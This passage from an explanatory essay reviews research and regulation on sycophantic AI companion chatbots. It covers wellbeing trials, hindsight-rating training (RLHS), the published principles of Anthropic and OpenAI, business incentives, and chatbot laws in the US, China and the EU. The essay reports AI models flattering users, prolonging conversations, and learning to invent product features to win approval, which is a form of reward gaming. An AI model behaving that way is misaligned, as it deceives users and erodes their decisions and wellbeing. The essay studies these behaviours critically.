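Zhang and colleagues found no sign that users with few friends gained more from companionship, or lost less, than users with many. Such a difference would be expected if a companion could replace people. They state that a single survey can't establish what causes what. Diyi Yang, who led the research, made a stronger claim in an article from Stanford (2026), saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Some users would agree, but others told the researchers that the chatbots had made them less lonely.

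*Living with AI Companions* (2026) looked at how people's use of companions develops over time. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, and this was statistically linked to less interaction with other people. Following people over time gives better evidence than asking them once, but it still doesn't prove that the companionship lowered their wellbeing. A bereavement, for example, could lead someone to rely on a chatbot, see less of their friends and feel worse.

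None of this applies directly to chatbots designed for therapy. Zhang and colleagues note that research on chatbots built for psychological support has found positive results.

### Chatbots against friends

A superstimulus must draw a stronger response than its natural counterpart. Most of these trials can't test that because they compare one chatbot with another. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing it. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The researchers also asked how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by the people in their lives.

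After three weeks, people who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and users were still slightly more inclined to turn to friends and family than to the chatbot for advice. On average, then, a flattering chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations nearly matched other people but did not surpass them.

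A chatbot that makes people feel almost as understood as their friends do may do some harm. People who had the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. The lower satisfaction was associated with a smaller gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by their friends, not with feeling understood by the chatbot alone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

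Ibrahim's trial also conflicts with Kirk's on feeling understood, which rose over three weeks in Ibrahim's and fell over four weeks in Kirk's. Ibrahim's flattering chatbot agreed with people's views, while Kirk's warm one mainly behaved like a friend, so agreement may keep people feeling understood for longer than friendliness does. The questions were also worded differently, which could explain the whole difference.

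One of Cheng's experiments separates the source of a reply from its content. AI wrote every reply, but some readers thought a person had. On a seven-point scale of how likely readers were to return, the human label added 0.67 points and flattery added 0.96. If the two effects simply add up, a flattering reply labelled as AI would score about 0.3 points higher than a frank one labelled as human, a difference well within the margin of error, and a flattering reply labelled as human would score highest. A chatbot's advantage is therefore that it agrees with people more than most friends would, not that people prefer machines.

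The results of these trials partly fit a superstimulus. People who used warm chatbots were sadder to stop and wanted AI companionship more, even though the chatbots' appeal faded and people's wellbeing didn't improve. For a month of light use, this is fairly good evidence for the second condition, that the response comes without the benefit it evolved to secure. The trials don't yet support the first condition, at least for the average person.

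The evidence counts against the claim that more warmth always attracts people more and keeps its hold. People disliked the strongest dose of warmth and got used to the milder one, and most of the differences were under 10 points out of 100. The word-game trial also complicates the comparison with mass-market products. Four weeks after it ended, the games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, even though they were the same for everyone. However, the trial was small, and a chatbot fitted to each player's reactions might have done better.

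Something can be a superstimulus even if people habituate to it. People tire of chocolate within a sitting, for example, but want it again the next day. Researchers can't tell whether warm chatbots lose their appeal unusually fast without measuring how fast a new human acquaintance does under the same conditions.

### Rare and severe cases

An average effect of zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people. If one user in 1,000 lost a full standard deviation of emotional health, the average would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations. Kirk's main trial could not have detected that, because it could only measure the average to within about 0.05.

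Counting incidents doesn't help much either. Participants had a button for reporting harm and used it only for technical problems. When there are no incidents among about 2,000 people, the true rate could still be up to about one in 670, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people). Among 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people.

The trial was also much gentler than real use can be. Participants had twenty ten-minute sessions over a month, less than three and a half hours in total, and the researchers monitored their welfare throughout. The trial included no long conversations, in which OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken. It also did not reproduce the attachments that some GPT-4o users had formed over many months.

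Case reports show terrible outcomes but have no comparison group. Many people are already in distress when they open a chatbot app. In the chat histories that Character.AI users shared with Zhang and colleagues, 18% of the conversations involving high self-disclosure touched on suicidal thoughts. Some users of any popular chatbot will therefore come to harm even if the chatbot does nothing to cause it. Because some users are in distress, a reply written to please will also sometimes reach a person who badly needs to hear something else.

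Researchers can't ethically assign people in crisis to a clingy or flattering chatbot, but they could learn from changes that companies have already made. OpenAI knows when each version of GPT-4o reached each user, so it could check whether signs of mania, psychosis or suicidal intent were more common among users who had received an update than among similar users who hadn't yet. With hundreds of millions of users, even an effect on one person in 10,000 might be detectable.

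## Other training targets, business incentives and law

OpenAI could learn what harm past updates did by comparing them, but to prevent further harm it would have to change what it rewards in training. A company can use ratings that people give once they know how things turned out, measures of long-term wellbeing, or written principles instead of immediate approval. It can also let users choose the model's personality. Delayed ratings have the most direct experimental support.

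### Ratings given after the outcome

People who rate advice on the spot have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and that buying a set is worth 1 if it has this feature and −1 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it does, the purchase is worth on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

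When only one set in five has the feature, the expected value of buying one is −0.6. But a chatbot that praises the set may persuade the shopper that there is a 90% chance it has the feature, which would make the expected value seem to be 0.8. Training on the shopper's immediate rating rewards the chatbot for creating this false belief.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the outcome of a chatbot's advice before they rate it. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so a language model simulates what follows from a shopper's decision, without seeing what the chatbot said. Exaggerating a television's features no longer improves the chatbot's rating, because the exaggeration can't change which features the television has.

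To test this, the researchers trained small open models from Meta as shop assistants. The assistant could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. If the customer bought a product that met their requirement, the purchase scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. During training, a larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. When this model rated conversations immediately, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while purchase scores fell below zero, and the assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked.

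Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the misleading assistant as much as the honest one until they found out what they had bought, so a company comparing the two on immediate satisfaction would have seen no meaningful difference. Training on hindsight also slightly improved the score on a sycophancy test unrelated to shopping. The original model scored 68.5% (lower is better), the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained on hindsight 66.7%.

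This method suits shopping unusually well because the buyer eventually learns a fact that settles whether the advice was good. Someone who asks whether to stop speaking to a sister may wait years for the outcome, and will never learn what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. A simulator can also be wrong. If it predicted better results from family confrontations than they really produce, training would teach the chatbot to recommend them, although flattery would still earn no extra reward.

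Hindsight also helps only if the user has learned the truth. Someone who still believes a chatbot's false claims will approve of them in hindsight too, as Bob the converted conspiracy theorist would.

### Wellbeing, principles and chosen personalities

Measuring users' wellbeing doesn't require them to judge replies. A company could survey the users of two versions of its product and keep the version whose users were doing better. It would need about 6,300 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the margin of error in Kirk's trial. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily survey that many. But the results would take weeks or months and apply to a whole version, so the training algorithm couldn't use them to identify which sentence helped.

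People who have left the product or are in crisis are also less likely to answer a survey. A company that optimized hard for reported wellbeing could end up with a chatbot that convinces people their lives are going well. Records of sleep, work or time with friends would be harder for the chatbot to inflate, but collecting them would give the company a great deal of private information.

In training on written principles, a language model compares possible replies against a text, and its verdicts become the training signal. The judge is therefore not the person receiving the praise, which is an advantage. But a model judge can still reward false claims, as happened in Liang's training runs, where the customer giving immediate ratings was also a language model. The judge's knowledge matters as much as its identity, because a model told to reward only deserved praise still has to work out whether,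 for example, a business plan deserves it.

Users who choose an AI's personality from a menu do so before receiving any particular compliment, so their choice is more deliberate than a thumbs-up. But many of Cheng's participants mistook flattery for objectivity, so a user could pick a flatterer believing it to be an honest critic. Based on the arithmetic of fitted products, a short menu can also provide much of the extra appeal of full personalization, so it may strengthen a superstimulus even though it respects the user's choice.

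### The constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training, and the document takes precedence over the company's other guidance. It says Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so it is fine for them to depend on Claude for it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also encouraging them to find other sources of support. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about the person is.

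OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behavior. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes faithfulness as the foundation and a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. Earlier versions of the Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Anthropic asks what a person would endorse on reflection, while OpenAI starts with what the person has asked for, within limits the company sets, so a request for lavish praise is an easier case under OpenAI's approach.

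Both companies also want their models to be warm, which makes the rule against flattery harder to follow. An earlier release, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In both Kirk's trial and *FIGS*, warmth and flattery tended to rise and fall together.

Evidence that models follow their developers' rules is mixed. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the thumbs-up reward used in training made the model sycophantic anyway. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to report the gaps. The research notes *Anthropic's comprehensive anti-sycophancy program and evaluation results* (2026) describe how the company looks for them. One Claude model talks to the model under test for dozens of exchanges,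 and another grades the conversation. This method catches problems that single questions miss, but a grader from the same family could apply the same standard of kindness as the tested model.

Outside tests don't have that weakness, and *FIGS* still found that recent models from both companies were often sycophantic by default. Written principles have therefore not eliminated the problem at either company, though they may have reduced it. Testing this would require training the same model with and without the relevant passages, and neither company has published that comparison for flattery.

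### Who decides what is good for the user

Training on any of these targets will sometimes go against what users say they like. The people who mourned GPT-4o hadn't asked for protection from it. Adults are free to spend an evening with a flattering chatbot, just as they are with a sentimental novel, and engineers who discount their thumbs-ups are arguably replacing the user's taste with their own. This objection is strongest for people who get little encouragement elsewhere, because the engineers have never met them and don't know what the praise does for them.

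But a person's own judgments can also conflict over time. In Liang's study, shoppers rated the misleading assistant much lower once they knew the outcome. A company that trains on the later rating still defers to its customers, but does so when they know more. Something similar applies to a person who enjoys a chatbot's company every evening and wishes each morning that they had gone to bed instead.

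This argument doesn't cover someone who knows the praise is exaggerated, has thought about it, and still wants it. Overruling that person is paternalistic. The best reason to do it is the effect on other people. Cheng's participants were less willing to apologize after a flattering AI response, and the person owed the apology had no say in how the response was rated.

A chatbot trained on something other than user approval can still flatter people who ask, for example by writing a gushing toast or playing an adoring character. Users lose only the flattery they didn't ask for. I doubt this is much of an imposition, but flattery on request does little for people who liked the unrequested praise because it seemed spontaneous.

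Someone still has to decide whose judgment counts. The product may have shaped the user's later judgment, the company has money at stake, and governments have their own interests. Xin (2026) compares American and Chinese policy in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and describes the American laws as letting users decide how close to get to a chatbot, with the state stepping in only for emergencies such as suicide. China's approach treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the rules. The risk is that the same officials judge both excessive flattery and violations of "socialist core values", because a single article of the Chinese rules forbids both.

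### What companies earn from attention

A company's choice of target also depends on how it makes money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company a cent. At 200 messages a month, the monthly profit is $18. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscription lasts ten months and earns $180. If a more compelling chatbot raises use to 300 messages and renewals to 95%, the monthly profit falls to $17, but the average subscription lasts twenty months and earns $340.

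With subscriptions, long conversations cost the company money, and it gains only when people come back. With advertising, longer conversations can be profitable in themselves. If each message costs a cent and brings in a cent and a half from ads, every extra message earns half a cent, even if the user never returns. Advertising therefore favors training on conversation length, while subscriptions favor training on retention. Both targets can produce superstimuli, since even subscribers may stay because they are attached to the product, not just because it is useful.

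In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, for people in the United States on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads, partly because ads create an incentive to increase engagement. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalize the ads they see on its other services.

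In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but did look at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later it set a goal of 5% more daily users. A company can keep a promise like this and still train a chatbot that people find hard to give up. Chai, by contrast, openly names screen time as a goal.

A company that makes its chatbot less flattering loses revenue if users leave for a more flattering rival. It is uncertain how many would leave, but people seem to value flattery more in personal matters than in practical decisions, so the pressure to flatter is probably greatest on companion apps. A law that binds every company would remove the disadvantage of acting alone, which may be one reason a large company would support regulation. Such a law can also burden small rivals more, as a startup group argued about California's newest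 chatbot law.

### What the laws cover

Most chatbot laws regulate what a company must disclose, how it treats minors, or what it does in a crisis. China's goes further:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Minors | Crisis response | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force | At the start and every three hours | No special rules | Required | Not covered |
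| California's SB 243 | In force | If users could be misled, and always for known minors | Break reminders, limits on sexual content | Required | Not covered |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | To children | Time limits, alerts to parents | Required | A July draft limited sycophancy towards children |
| China's interim measures | In force since July 2026 | To everyone | No virtual partners or relatives | Required | Bans dependence as a goal |
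| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban in force | Required | Bans exploiting vulnerability due to age | Not covered | Only through the ban on harmful manipulation |

New York's chatbot law was among the first of its kind, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's was the first to add protections tailored to minors. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), companies must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

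These reminders don't address how attachment seems to form. Kirk's participants talked for about ten minutes at a time, so they would never have seen a three-hour reminder, yet they became sadder about stopping. Many devoted users of companion chatbots also already know that they are talking to a machine.

In 2025, California came close to regulating how companion chatbots encourage engagement. An earlier version of the bill that became law, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, required reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The enacted law omits this requirement. The week it was enacted, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on children's access to companions, after what Lima-Strong (2025) describes in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* as aggressive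 lobbying by technology groups.

The idea returned in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) described a version that defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Companies would have had to prevent replies to children that were sycophantic enough to impair their autonomy or choices. Because the definition included effects, it could have covered flattery that nobody intended. But it also required a link to engagement, so praise that misled a child without increasing use might not have counted.

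The July version would also have limited personalization by requiring chatbots to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent allowed the chatbot to remember them. It would have capped single conversations at one hour and daily use at two, banned product advertisements during chats, and barred chatbots from suggesting that a child needed to return frequently. Each intentional violation could have brought a fine of up to $15,000 per child, or up to $15 million if it affected 1,000 children.

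Legislators amended the bill again before Newsom signed it on September 10. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the signed law includes time limits for minors, safety plans and alerts to parents about threats of self-harm, and that OpenAI supported it. His short account doesn't mention sycophancy. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that independent auditors will check compliance but their reports will stay confidential.

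China's measures address the target most directly. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or question-answering tools, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Article 8 bans pleasing users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships are damaged. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026).

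Other articles apply to practices that researchers have documented. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there, which would rule out the "one more thing" reply. Companies also need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from conversations, which could include much of what people confide to a companion.

Enforcing the ban on dependence will be harder. MiniMax trains on how long people stay, and Article 10 forbids that only if the goal is to induce dependence. A regulator would have to infer the goal from training records or from what happened to users. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the measures for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable people too narrowly, and want mental state taken into account. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although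 the authorities can also order a service to close.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Like California's July draft, it covers effects as well as intentions. The ban would be hard to apply to an ordinary flattering chatbot, because the trials so far found average effects on wellbeing close to zero. It would apply much more clearly to a chatbot that targeted a vulnerable minority, as in the experiments with simulated users, but someone would first have to detect the targeting.

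The United States has no comparable federal statute, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate consumer protection inquiry, which reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Neither inquiry is a finding of wrongdoing. The commission's power over deception could apply to training targets without a new law. If a company promises not to optimize for time spent, its reward models and launch criteria are evidence of whether it kept that promise.
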